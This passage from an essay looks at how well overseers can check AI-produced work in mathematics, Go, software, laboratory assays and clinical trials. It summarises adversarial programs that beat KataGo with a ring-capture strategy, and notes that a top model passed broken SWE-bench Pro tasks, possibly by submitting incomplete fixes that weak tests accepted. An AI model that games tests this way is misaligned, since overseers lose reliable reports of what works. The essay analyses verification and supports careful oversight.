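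AI referees are faster than human ones but less reliable than the kernel. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the AI refereeing tool OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, which may not be among the 722. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions survived revision. In another case, GPT-6 Pro repaired a flawed proof. Three further AI reviews found nothing wrong with it, but OSVerify then found an error that invalidated it, so several AI reviews may all miss the same error.

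When a result does have a Lean proof, an overseer still has to check whether it matches the manuscript. Qiu and colleagues point to one manuscript whose theorem applies only to two-dimensional objects of a certain kind, a condition that the Lean version omits. OpenAI's documentation acknowledges the difference.

A formal proof may also differ from the argument it is meant to translate. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot an incorrect proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong, as setting *x* = 0 shows. When they asked the chatbot to translate this argument into Lean, it instead found the right factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and wrote a correct proof. Lean accepted that proof, so the theorem is true, but this does not make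 the original argument valid.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. In one step, the paper gives a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function, but the Lean code proves a weaker bound that uses five. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

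Whether this matters depends on what the overseer is approving. Someone who needs only the theorem can rely on the Lean proof after checking the statement, but someone who wants to reuse a step from the paper needs to check that step separately. Outsiders can't do either check until the work is released. In late October OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework in particle physics, exists in the rigorous sense mathematicians require. OpenAI has not released the 1,147-page proof, and a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before it is released.

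### Move 37 and the meaning of a win

A game's rules determine who won, so the result can show whether a strange move was good the same day it is played. For example, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol a few hours after playing Move 37, which it estimated a human would play about one time in 10,000.

The win was good evidence that AlphaGo could beat Lee, but weak evidence about Move 37. AlphaGo played about a hundred other moves in that game, and it might have won with an ordinary move in place of Move 37. It might even have won if Move 37 was a mistake. Lee's win in the fourth game was likewise weak evidence about his most famous move, Move 78. AlphaGo played badly after that move and lost, and people called the move divine, but in 2019 Lee told the Yonhap news agency that he had won because of a bug in the program.

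An overseer would judge a move by having strong programs play many games from the same position, half with that move and half with the best alternative. Suppose the move raises the chance of winning from 50% to 52%. The standard deviation of a single win-or-loss result is about 0.5, so by Lehr's rule each of the two moves needs 16 × 0.5²/0.02², or 10,000 games. Computers can play that many, but the result depends on which programs play. If none of them plays the reply that refutes the move, the move will look better than it is.

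The same limit applies to a whole program. KataGo, a free Go program, plays far better than any human and learned largely from games against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could easily beat the new program. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo did not detect the threat until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based opponent without a computer's help.

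KataGo had won a huge number of games before this, but almost none against opponents who played that way. A million wins without a loss would show that a program loses fewer than about three games in a million against opponents like the ones it has already faced, but would be very little evidence of how it does against opponents who look for its weaknesses. An overseer would therefore want people to attack a program deliberately before approving it for use against any opponent.

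Defences have helped only partly. KataGo's developers added ring-shaped positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that approach and two others: repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring. This is discouraging because Go should be an easy case, since the rules are fixed, every game has a clear winner, and the defenders knew what kind of attack to expect.

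### What passing tests establishes

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Passing a whole test suite shows that the program gave the expected results on those inputs, but testing every possible input is rarely possible. A function that takes two 32-bit integers has about 18 billion billion inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need nearly 600 years to try them all. Programmers instead test typical inputs and those most likely to cause trouble.

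A programmer can do better by writing a formal specification of what the code should do and having a tool prove that the code meets it for every input. The specification creates the same difficulty as a formal statement in Lean. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the larger of two numbers, *a* and *b*. If the specification says only that the result must be at least *a*, a function that always returns *a* will pass.

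Their remedy is to also check that the specification rules out any result except the one the code gives. The correct function would then fail with this specification, which exposes the gap. But if the code and the specification share a mistake, both checks pass, so someone still has to compare the specification with what the user wanted. Even in one collection of specifications written by experts, an earlier analysis had found that 10% were wrong, and Zeng and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in another 18%.

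Ordinary tests also miss qualities that matter to the people who maintain the code. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied this using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to grade AI-written fixes for 500 real problems from open-source software projects. METR asked four maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, to review 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who had written them.

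The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so their judgements are noisy or their standards have changed. METR allowed for this by dividing each AI model's approval rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% approval would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, approval was on average about 24 percentage points below the automatic score. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written fixes that pass the tests. Some of the rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, which better tests might have caught. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which few tests measure.

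The study does not show that AI systems are unable to write acceptable code. The newest model in it dates from September 2025. Each model had one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without some of their usual automatic checks.

Tests can also reject good work. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

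METR had found that tests rejected valid fixes less often. When its maintainers reviewed a few fixes that had failed the tests, they found valid ones for only one of 27 problems. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding because METR's sample was small and OpenAI had deliberately looked at the problems models failed most often. As models improve, they fail fewer of the problems with sound tests, so faulty tests cause a larger share of the remaining failures. A benchmark can therefore become less informative as scores approach perfect.

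OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An AI-assisted review classified 200 of them as broken, and a separate review by software engineers classified 249 as broken. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, and some let incomplete fixes pass. In other cases, the instructions left out a requirement or pointed to the wrong behaviour. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

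The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By the lower count of broken tasks, 531 were sound, but a score of 80.3% means passing 587, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. It may have submitted incomplete fixes that weak tests accepted, or correctly guessed requirements that the instructions left out. Readers can't tell which from the score alone, and this is a particular problem when developers also use such tests as rewards in training.

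These checks each test a single piece of code, so they don't show whether more code leads to software that people want. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads (reported in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*). When activity rises by 180%, each release takes more than twice as much activity as before.

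Some of the extra activity may go into improvements that don't need a new release, or into work that will be released later. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of value, because users have limited time and a useful new program may draw them away from an older one. But a company that judged its AI tools by coding activity would conclude that they had nearly tripled its output, even though its download figures would offer little evidence that users had benefited.

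## Laboratory assays

An *assay* is a laboratory test that measures a property of a sample, such as the purity of a chemical or how tightly one protein attaches to another. Assays fall between the fast checks of mathematics and software and the slow ones of medicine and policy. Researchers can repeat an experiment and assign samples to treatments at random, so they can control noise and confounding fairly well. But making a molecule or material to test takes days to months, and the assay usually measures a stand-in for how well it would work in its intended use.

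### From a design to a measurement

Many medicines work by attaching to a protein in the body, called the target, and blocking or activating it. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a campaign in which two of the company's AI models designed *minibinders*, small proteins meant to attach tightly to a target. The models ran specialised design software, ranked the candidates by how well they were expected to bind, and submitted 30 designs per target. A session covering many targets lasted 48 hours and could use up to 12,500 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $31,000 at an assumed $2.50 an hour.

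Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested the designs, which takes weeks. To make a protein, a laboratory typically orders DNA that encodes it, puts the DNA into bacteria and purifies the protein they produce. Some designs fail at this stage because the bacteria don't make the protein or because the protein clumps together.

To measure binding, technicians commonly fix the target to a sensor and wash the design over it. The signal rises as the design attaches and falls as it comes off again. From the two rates they calculate the *dissociation constant*, *K*, which is the concentration at which the design occupies half of the target molecules. At any concentration *C*, it occupies a fraction

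*C*/(*C* + *K*).

At a concentration of 10 nanomolar, a design with a *K* of 10 nanomolar occupies half of the target, while one with a *K* of 1,000 nanomolar occupies 1%. Anthropic counts a design as high-affinity if its *K* is below 10 nanomolar, because a drug that binds tightly works at a lower dose.

Technicians need *controls* to interpret a signal. They run a protein known to bind, which should produce a signal, and an unrelated protein, which shouldn't. If the unrelated protein also sticks, the assay can't distinguish a good design from a bad one. One target in Anthropic's campaign clumped and stuck to other things indiscriminately, so the company left it out of the results. Technicians also repeat measurements, and they can place samples at random on the test plate. Samples at the edge dry out faster, so a laboratory that put every new design there might mistake the effect of drying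 for an effect of the design.

The companies tested 1,320 designs, and 354 of them (about 27%) bound. For 14 of the 15 remaining targets, at least one design worked. Anthropic puts the typical success rate at 10–15%, but that figure comes from a public database with a different mix of targets. Many of Anthropic's targets were well-studied benchmarks. For one target, RBX1, 40% of one model's designs bound, compared with 3.7% of entries in an earlier open competition. None of 90 designs for maltose-binding protein clearly worked. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, but it did not make the measurements itself. It plans further tests to confirm the figures.

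The other 966 designs had passed the models' computer screening but failed in the laboratory. An overseer would therefore be unwise to approve a design based on the software's prediction, but doesn't need to understand why a strange-looking protein should bind, because the assay can show within weeks whether it does.

Tight binding doesn't show that a protein is useful, and Anthropic says a tight binder is only the first step towards a drug. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) describes a similar gap between a laboratory result and a treatment. An AI model redesigned proteins that turn adult cells into stem cells, and in the laboratory the new versions raised markers of that change more than 50-fold compared with the natural ones. Researchers saw the effect again in cells from several donors, so it is unlikely to be luck. But repeating an experiment on cells in a dish can't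 show whether a treatment based on those proteins would help a patient.

### The A-Lab dispute

Someone also has to interpret the instrument data, and AI can make this much faster. In a second experiment, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw files from two chemical tests of one sample. Claude returned both analyses within 23 minutes and measured the purity at 96.4%, compared with 96.33% in the laboratory's own analysis. The laboratory's finished report had taken four days. When interpreting a follow-up test, Claude first reported that four peaks had disappeared when only two had, then corrected itself.

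A laboratory that acts on such errors can report substances it never made. Critics believe this happened at the A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An Autonomous Laboratory for the Accelerated Synthesis of Novel Materials* (2023) that the lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Its 58 targets were compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. Software proposed recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and more software identified the products and chose another recipe if the target was missing. By the lab's own measure, 37% of the 355 recipes it tried worked.

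It identified the products by *X-ray diffraction*. A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on how its atoms are spaced, so each material produces a characteristic pattern of peaks. The software started with a possible set of crystals in the powder, calculated the pattern they would produce, and adjusted the set until the calculated pattern matched the measured one as closely as possible. A recipe counted as successful if the target seemed to make up more than half of the product.

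Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, publicly questioned the results within days. He then joined Leeman, Liu and colleagues in reanalysing 43 reported products, slightly more than the headline number. They concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Some of the calculated patterns matched the measured ones too poorly to identify anything.

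Leeman and colleagues' other main objection concerned how the atoms were arranged. The predicted compounds were ordered, with each metal in its own positions, but in real materials similar metals often share positions at random. The ordered and disordered versions contain the same elements and can have many of the same peaks, but an ordered crystal often has extra ones. Leeman and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered versions that chemists already knew.

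Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, acknowledged that a person could fit the X-ray diffraction patterns better than the software had, but he defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do. That is a reasonable defence of the robotics, since the A-Lab chose recipes and carried them out with little help. But it doesn't answer the objection that the materials may be disordered. Fitting an ordered structure more carefully does not show that a material is ordered, because a disordered structure might fit just as well.

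If Leeman and colleagues are right, the software's error was a bias, so more samples would not have removed it. An overseer would have needed a different kind of check, such as an expert reading of the patterns or a measurement that distinguishes the metals more clearly. Rereading the patterns took little effort here because the A-Lab team had published them.

### An enzyme system with no known function

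A laboratory can identify something correctly without knowing what it does. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports a find from the company's new biology laboratory. Anthropic's AI agents had searched DNA databases for unusual *reverse transcriptases*, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*, about 950 agents searched for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 of the enzymes, selected about 3,500 candidate systems and shortlisted 20.

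In one of these, an agent noticed a long series of DNA repeats beside the enzyme's gene. The repeats resembled those of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART, and its scientists carried out the laboratory work. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* describes two checks. The scientists first looked at data from a 2022 experiment on a virus that infects bacteria and found that the repeats produced many small RNA molecules. They then put the repeats into *E. coli* and detected small RNAs again.

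These checks show that cells copy the repeats into RNA, but they do not show whether the enzyme is active, whether it uses those RNAs, or what the system is for. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the finding "preliminary" but said it might be a new gene-editing mechanism. The evidence so far gives little support for that possibility. Researchers described CRISPR's repeats in 1987, but did not show that they were part of a defence system until 2007 or make CRISPR a programmable cutting tool until 2012.

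Scientists also disagree about who found ART. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he had found the enzymes in 2022 and his group had identified the RNAs more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that his group used the same 2022 data. The work was unpublished, but he had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript to Claude. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists could not see them.

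In Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre says he can't show that Anthropic took his work deliberately. He thinks his material may have reached the model in training, but finds it more plausible that Anthropic's scientists contributed more knowledge and direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the six people who wrote Anthropic's paper are senior molecular biologists. That paper, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, cites session transcripts in which Claude spots the repeats by reading the DNA directly. The transcripts are good evidence of how the search went, but not of what Claude had learned beforehand.

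The dispute gives no reason to doubt that ART exists. If the Copenhagen group found it independently, the finding is more credible. But an overseer who uses the finding to judge Claude's next proposal needs to know how much Claude contributed to it. A model that succeeded because it had seen the answer, or because experts had guided it, may do much worse on a problem nobody has studied.

In November, Anthropic reported a second project, on *vaults*, hollow protein shells that biologists discovered in 1986 and still can't explain. With Claude's help, Anthropic's scientists searched about 15 billion proteins for bacterial and viral relatives of the main vault protein and chose 44 to test. They managed to produce 15, seven of which formed vault-like shells, and high-resolution microscopy confirmed the shape of four, according to Dir.bg's *Anthropic използва Claude, за да разкрие непозната структура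 на бактериален протеин*. Athukoralage, Yoon and colleagues' paper, *Prokaryotic homologs of the major vault protein form engineerable vault nanocapsules*, reports that eight formed shells, not seven.

Claude helped cut the time to purify the shells from about three days to 90 minutes, but an additive it suggested for another experiment delayed the work by two weeks. A bad suggestion in the laboratory wastes much more time than a bad line of code, which a test might catch in seconds. Mestre objected to this project too, because he had been using Claude to model how such shells assemble. Anthropic denied that his work had influenced the project, according to *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026).

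In 2025, José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London tested Google's AI co-scientist, a system of AI agents that propose and rank hypotheses, on a problem they had spent years working out. They gave it the question of how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacterial species. Their unpublished experiments showed that the DNA travels in particles that take tails from different viruses. Two days later, the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched their answer, which they could judge immediately because they had already done the experiments. *New Scientist* later reported that the system had received a 2023 paper by the team that described the DNA taking viral tails, so it had less to work out than the first reports suggested.

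A fairer test uses a question nobody has answered yet. In *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (2025), Guan and colleagues asked the co-scientist for ways to treat liver scarring. It suggested three kinds of drug target, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in liver tissue grown in the laboratory. This result is encouraging, but three targets are far too few to estimate a success rate, and grown tissue only approximates a patient's liver.

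### From the laboratory to approval

In drug development, promising results from laboratory and animal tests are often misleading. In *How to Improve R&D Productivity* (2010), Paul, Mytelka and colleagues estimated that of the drug candidates entering the last round of these tests, 69% go on to human trials but only about 8% are eventually approved.

Most of the losses come after the candidates have passed every laboratory test. *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), by the trade group BIO and its partners, gives the share of drug programmes that advanced from each stage: 52% from first trials in humans, 28.9% from mid-sized trials that look for a benefit, 57.8% from large trials and 90.6% from the regulator's review. Multiplied together, these rates imply that 7.9% of programmes entering human trials lead to an approved drug. Companies also drop drugs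 for commercial reasons, so the assays were not necessarily wrong about the other 92%. But in *Phase II and Phase III Failures: 2013–2015* (2016), Harrison found that where companies gave a reason for a failure, 52% of the drugs had not worked well enough and 24% were unsafe.

An assay can accurately measure a drug's effect and still mislead if the theory behind it is wrong. Semagacestat, developed by Eli Lilly, blocks an enzyme that helps make amyloid, the protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The drug reduced amyloid production, but Lilly stopped its large trials in 2010 because patients who took it declined faster than those on a placebo and had more skin cancer. The enzyme also cuts many other proteins, and measuring amyloid could not show the effects of blocking those cuts.

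Animal tests can also miss a danger. In 2006, six volunteers in London became critically ill within hours of receiving TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates immune cells. They had received about one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. Researchers later found that the corresponding immune cells in monkeys lacked the protein that the antibody attaches to.

In *Refining the Impact of Genetic Evidence on Clinical Success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed clinically if human genetic studies linked their target to the disease. Such studies draw on natural genetic differences between people, so they can partly test whether the target affects the disease, an assumption behind the laboratory assays.

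AI has so far helped more with the properties that assays measure than with whether drugs work in patients. In *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* (2024), Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues counted trials completed by the end of 2023. Of 24 AI-discovered drugs, 21 (88%) succeeded in their first human trials, which mainly test safety and dosing, compared with 52% in BIO's figures. In the next stage, which tests whether a drug works, four of ten succeeded. If the true rate were still BIO's 28.9%, four or more successes in ten would happen by chance about one time in three.

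## Medical treatments

Regulators usually want randomised trials of a new drug, because a laboratory assay can't establish that the drug helps patients. These trials, which assign treatment at random, handle confounding better than any other check in medicine, but they can take years. Drug developers often try to shorten the wait by measuring something that changes sooner than patients' health, and this has sometimes led to serious mistakes.

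### How randomisation removes confounding

When doctors and patients choose a treatment themselves, their reasons are often related to health. For years, women who took hormones after menopause had less heart disease than women who didn't. The hormones also lowered cholesterol, so it seemed plausible that they protected the heart. But the women who took them tended to be wealthier and healthier to begin with. The Women's Health Initiative, an American research programme, then randomly assigned about 16,600 women to take either a combination of two hormones or a placebo. In 2002 it reported that the women on hormones had slightly more heart disease.

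Random assignment works because a coin toss has no connection with a patient's age, income or genes. The two groups therefore differ only by chance before treatment starts, even in causes of disease that nobody has discovered. Chance may still put more frail patients in one group, but it does not systematically favor either.

Researchers can still bias the comparison between the drug and the placebo. They hide the next assignment from the doctors enrolling patients, who might otherwise steer frail patients away from a drug they distrust. In a *double-blind* trial, neither patients nor doctors know who is taking the placebo, so their expectations can't affect what they report. Researchers also count all patients in their original groups, including those who stopped taking the drug. Patients who stop are often doing badly, so leaving them out would make the drug look better than it is.

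### What a trial leaves open

Randomisation doesn't shorten the wait for the outcome or make rare harms easier to detect. If none of 1,500 people taking a drug suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 500, by the 3/*n* rule. Even uncommon harms matter, because many treatments have small benefits. In the Systolic Hypertension in the Elderly Program, a trial of blood-pressure treatment, there were 2.71 strokes and cases of coronary disease per 100 people per year on placebo and 1.87 on treatment. Doctors therefore had to treat about 120 people for a year to prevent one stroke or case of coronary disease. An equally serious side effect in one of those 120 people would have cancelled the benefit.

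Some harms appear long after any trial would have ended. From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women a synthetic hormone called diethylstilbestrol to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in the women's daughters, most of whom were in their teens or early twenties. A trial that followed every mother until she gave birth would have missed these cancers. Health records can reveal such harms because they cover more people for longer, but treatment wasn't randomized, so comparisons are again subject to confounding.

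### Surrogate outcomes and Prentice's condition

The true outcome of a treatment is how long patients live and how well they feel and function. Researchers may instead measure a surrogate, which can be a laboratory value such as cholesterol, an image such as a tumour scan, or a physical sign such as blood pressure. Using a surrogate can make a trial shorter. Some surrogates can also make it smaller, because they change in more patients than the true outcome does.

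Fleming and DeMets write in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that a treatment's effect on a surrogate must reliably predict its effect on the true outcome. Many measurements predict which patients will do badly, but meeting this requirement is harder.

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, made the idea exact. He called a measurement a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. To ensure this, he required that once the surrogate is known, the treatment tells nothing further about the true outcome. Let *x* be the treatment, *S*(*t*) the history of the surrogate up to time *t*, and λ the rate at which patients still alive at that time die. The condition is

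λ(*t*; *S*(*t*), *x*) = λ(*t*; *S*(*t*)).

The surrogate must also carry some information about the risk of death, so λ(*t*; *S*(*t*)) must differ from λ(*t*).

A simpler version, with a surrogate *S* that researchers measure once, shows why this works. A treated patient's chance of dying is an average over the possible values of *S*:

P(death | *x*) = Σ P(death | *S*, *x*) × P(*S* | *x*).

Under Prentice's condition, the first factor is P(death | *S*), so the treatment can affect the death rate only by changing *S*. Changing *S* also changes the death rate, unless the effects of the changes happen to cancel out. Prentice has to exclude that case separately.

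A surrogate can correlate with the outcome and still fail to predict a treatment's effect on it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 4% of heart patients with a steady heartbeat die within a year, compared with 10% of those with frequent extra beats. A drug raises the share of patients with a steady heartbeat from 20% to 80%. If Prentice's condition holds, the one-year death rate falls from 8.8% to 5.2%.

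Now suppose the drug also harms the heart in another way, adding five percentage points to every treated patient's risk of death. Treated patients with a steady heartbeat still do better than treated patients without one (9% die, compared with 15%), so the correlation is as strong as before. But 10.2% of treated patients die, more than the 8.8% without treatment. The condition fails because a patient with a steady heartbeat has a 9% risk of death on the drug and 4% off it.

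A surrogate and an outcome can also be correlated because they share a cause. If scarred heart muscle causes both extra beats and deaths, a drug that stops the beats without healing the scar won't prevent the deaths. Shared causes make Prentice's condition hard to test. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that data can satisfy the condition even when a treatment's effect on the surrogate doesn't produce its effect on the outcome.

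Prentice stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare two blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when they compare two cholesterol drugs. Smoking could serve as a surrogate for lung cancer in a trial of anti-smoking lessons, but not in a trial of a pill meant to prevent cancer in smokers. This is a problem for an overseer judging a drug that works in a new way, because the evidence for the surrogate comes from older drugs.

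The guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. One difficulty is that a trial may be too small to detect a further effect of treatment. Researchers can instead compare many trials to see whether the treatments that improved the surrogate most also improved the true outcome most. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* reports that proposed surrogates usually predict which patients will fare better, but less often predict which treatments will work better.

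### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them hoping to prevent these deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began enrolling patients in June 1987, tested three of the drugs: encainide, flecainide and moricizine.

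In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, researchers first gave patients the drugs openly to see whether any of them suppressed extra heartbeats. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), a drug did so in 1,727 of 2,309 patients. The researchers then randomly assigned only these patients to an active drug or a placebo. In April 1989 they stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients taking them had died. The final figures, from the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, cover an average of ten months per patient.

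| | Active drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the encainide comparison | 432 | 425 |
| Patients in the flecainide comparison | 323 | 318 |
| Deaths from irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

About 8.3% of patients on the two drugs died, compared with 3.5% on placebo. The researchers kept testing moricizine until August 1991, when they stopped that part early too because of excess deaths, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*.

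These drugs had suppressed extra heartbeats, the surrogate measure, in every randomised patient. They must have affected survival in some other way, but in 1991 the researchers still did not know how.

An individual doctor would have had little chance of noticing the problem. Among 50 such patients, the doctor could expect about four deaths in ten months with the drugs and two without, and heart attack survivors often die anyway. Milder events such as fainting, chest pain and further heart attacks were about as common on the drugs as on placebo, so they would not have alerted the doctor either.

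A randomised trial makes a fair comparison for the people in it, but it can't show how different patients would respond. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have wrongly applied the result of a flecainide trial to people with other heart conditions, although everyone in the trial had survived a heart attack.

### Cancer drugs approved on early evidence

Patients may die while researchers wait for the true outcome, so regulators sometimes knowingly accept a surrogate. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has given *accelerated approval* to drugs for serious conditions if they improve a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The manufacturer must then run a confirmatory trial. If the trial confirms the benefit, the FDA can grant regular approval, and if not, it can withdraw the drug.

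Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed up cancer drugs to which the FDA had granted accelerated approval. They counted each use separately because one drug may treat several cancers. They had more than five years of follow-up for 46 uses. Confirmatory trials showed that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life in 20 of these (43%), yet the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval. It had withdrawn approval for another ten, and the remaining seven were still awaiting a decision after a median of 6.3 years.

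The FDA could convert some approvals for drugs that had not shown a benefit because many confirmatory trials also used surrogates. Of all 48 conversions in the study, including more recent ones, 19 relied on longer survival, 21 on *progression-free survival* (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies), and seven on tumour shrinkage. The FDA made the remaining conversion even though the confirmatory trial had failed.

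A newer count gives a lower figure, partly because it counts only longer survival as a benefit. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, examined 90 cancer drug uses approved from 2012 to 2020, using trial results up to November 2024. Trials had shown longer survival for 27 uses and no survival benefit for 30, and the effect on survival was still unknown for the other 33.

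More time after regular approval usually doesn't settle whether a cancer drug lengthens survival. In *Assessing outcomes emerging after conversion to regular approval for cancer drug indications*, Tibau, Romano and colleagues (2025) looked at 77 confirmatory trials of drugs that had moved from accelerated to regular approval. At the time of that conversion, 25 of the trials had shown longer survival, and only seven more did so over a median of five further years. Once a drug has regular approval, the FDA also has less leverage to make its manufacturer finish further trials, as Cliff points out in AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024).

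The remaining drugs may still be useful. Some trials had no comparison group, and others had not run long enough. In slower cancers, treatments that patients take later can make any difference in survival harder to detect, and Cliff recommends measuring quality of life carefully in such cases.

The confirmatory trials that finish first can also give too favourable a picture. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* reports that trials showing a large benefit took a median of 2.34 years, compared with 3.91 years for the others. Larger effects need fewer patients to detect, and companies have more reason to hurry when a trial is going well. Anyone who counts only finished trials will therefore tend to overestimate how often the surrogate endpoint was right.

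Accelerated approval may still be worthwhile. Naci and colleagues estimate that early access gave about 179,000 patients on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, 76,000 extra years of life in total, or about five months each on average. Three of the 90 uses accounted for 68% of the gain, and four shortened lives. The estimate counts no gain from drugs without survival data, so it may be too low. The extra cost was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. Requiring proof of longer survival would have kept out many ineffective drugs, but would also have delayed the three that helped most.

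### RECOVERY and dexamethasone

Some of the delay in medicine comes from how people organise trials. In RECOVERY, a British trial of Covid-19 treatments, doctors enrolled the first patient on 19 March 2020. On 16 June, 89 days later, the researchers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid already in wide use, reduced deaths.

*Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19* gives the full results of a trial that randomly assigned 2,104 patients to dexamethasone for up to ten days and 4,321 to usual care alone. Within 28 days, 22.9% of the dexamethasone group had died, compared with 25.7% of the usual-care group. The benefit was greatest for patients on ventilators, of whom 29.3% died with the drug and 41.4% without it. Among patients receiving oxygen but not on a ventilator, the figures were 23.3% and 26.2%. Patients who needed neither did not benefit. More of them died with dexamethasone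 (17.8%) than without it (14.0%), though that difference could be due to chance.

The trial had no placebo, so doctors knew who was taking the drug. This mattered less than usual because doctors' hopes can't easily affect whether they record a death.

The researchers kept the trial simple enough for busy hospitals. Staff at 176 National Health Service hospitals enrolled patients during ordinary care and filled in short forms, and the researchers took much of the follow-up data from health records. They also compared several treatments with the same usual-care group. At 100 patients a month, enrolling 6,425 would have taken more than five years instead of less than three months.

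In 2020 American doctors gave more than 90,000 people with COVID-19 blood plasma from recovered patients. Despite its size, the programme couldn't establish whether the plasma worked, because it had no randomised comparison group. The randomised RECOVERY trial later tested plasma in about 11,600 patients, and 24% died both in the group that received it and in the group that didn't.

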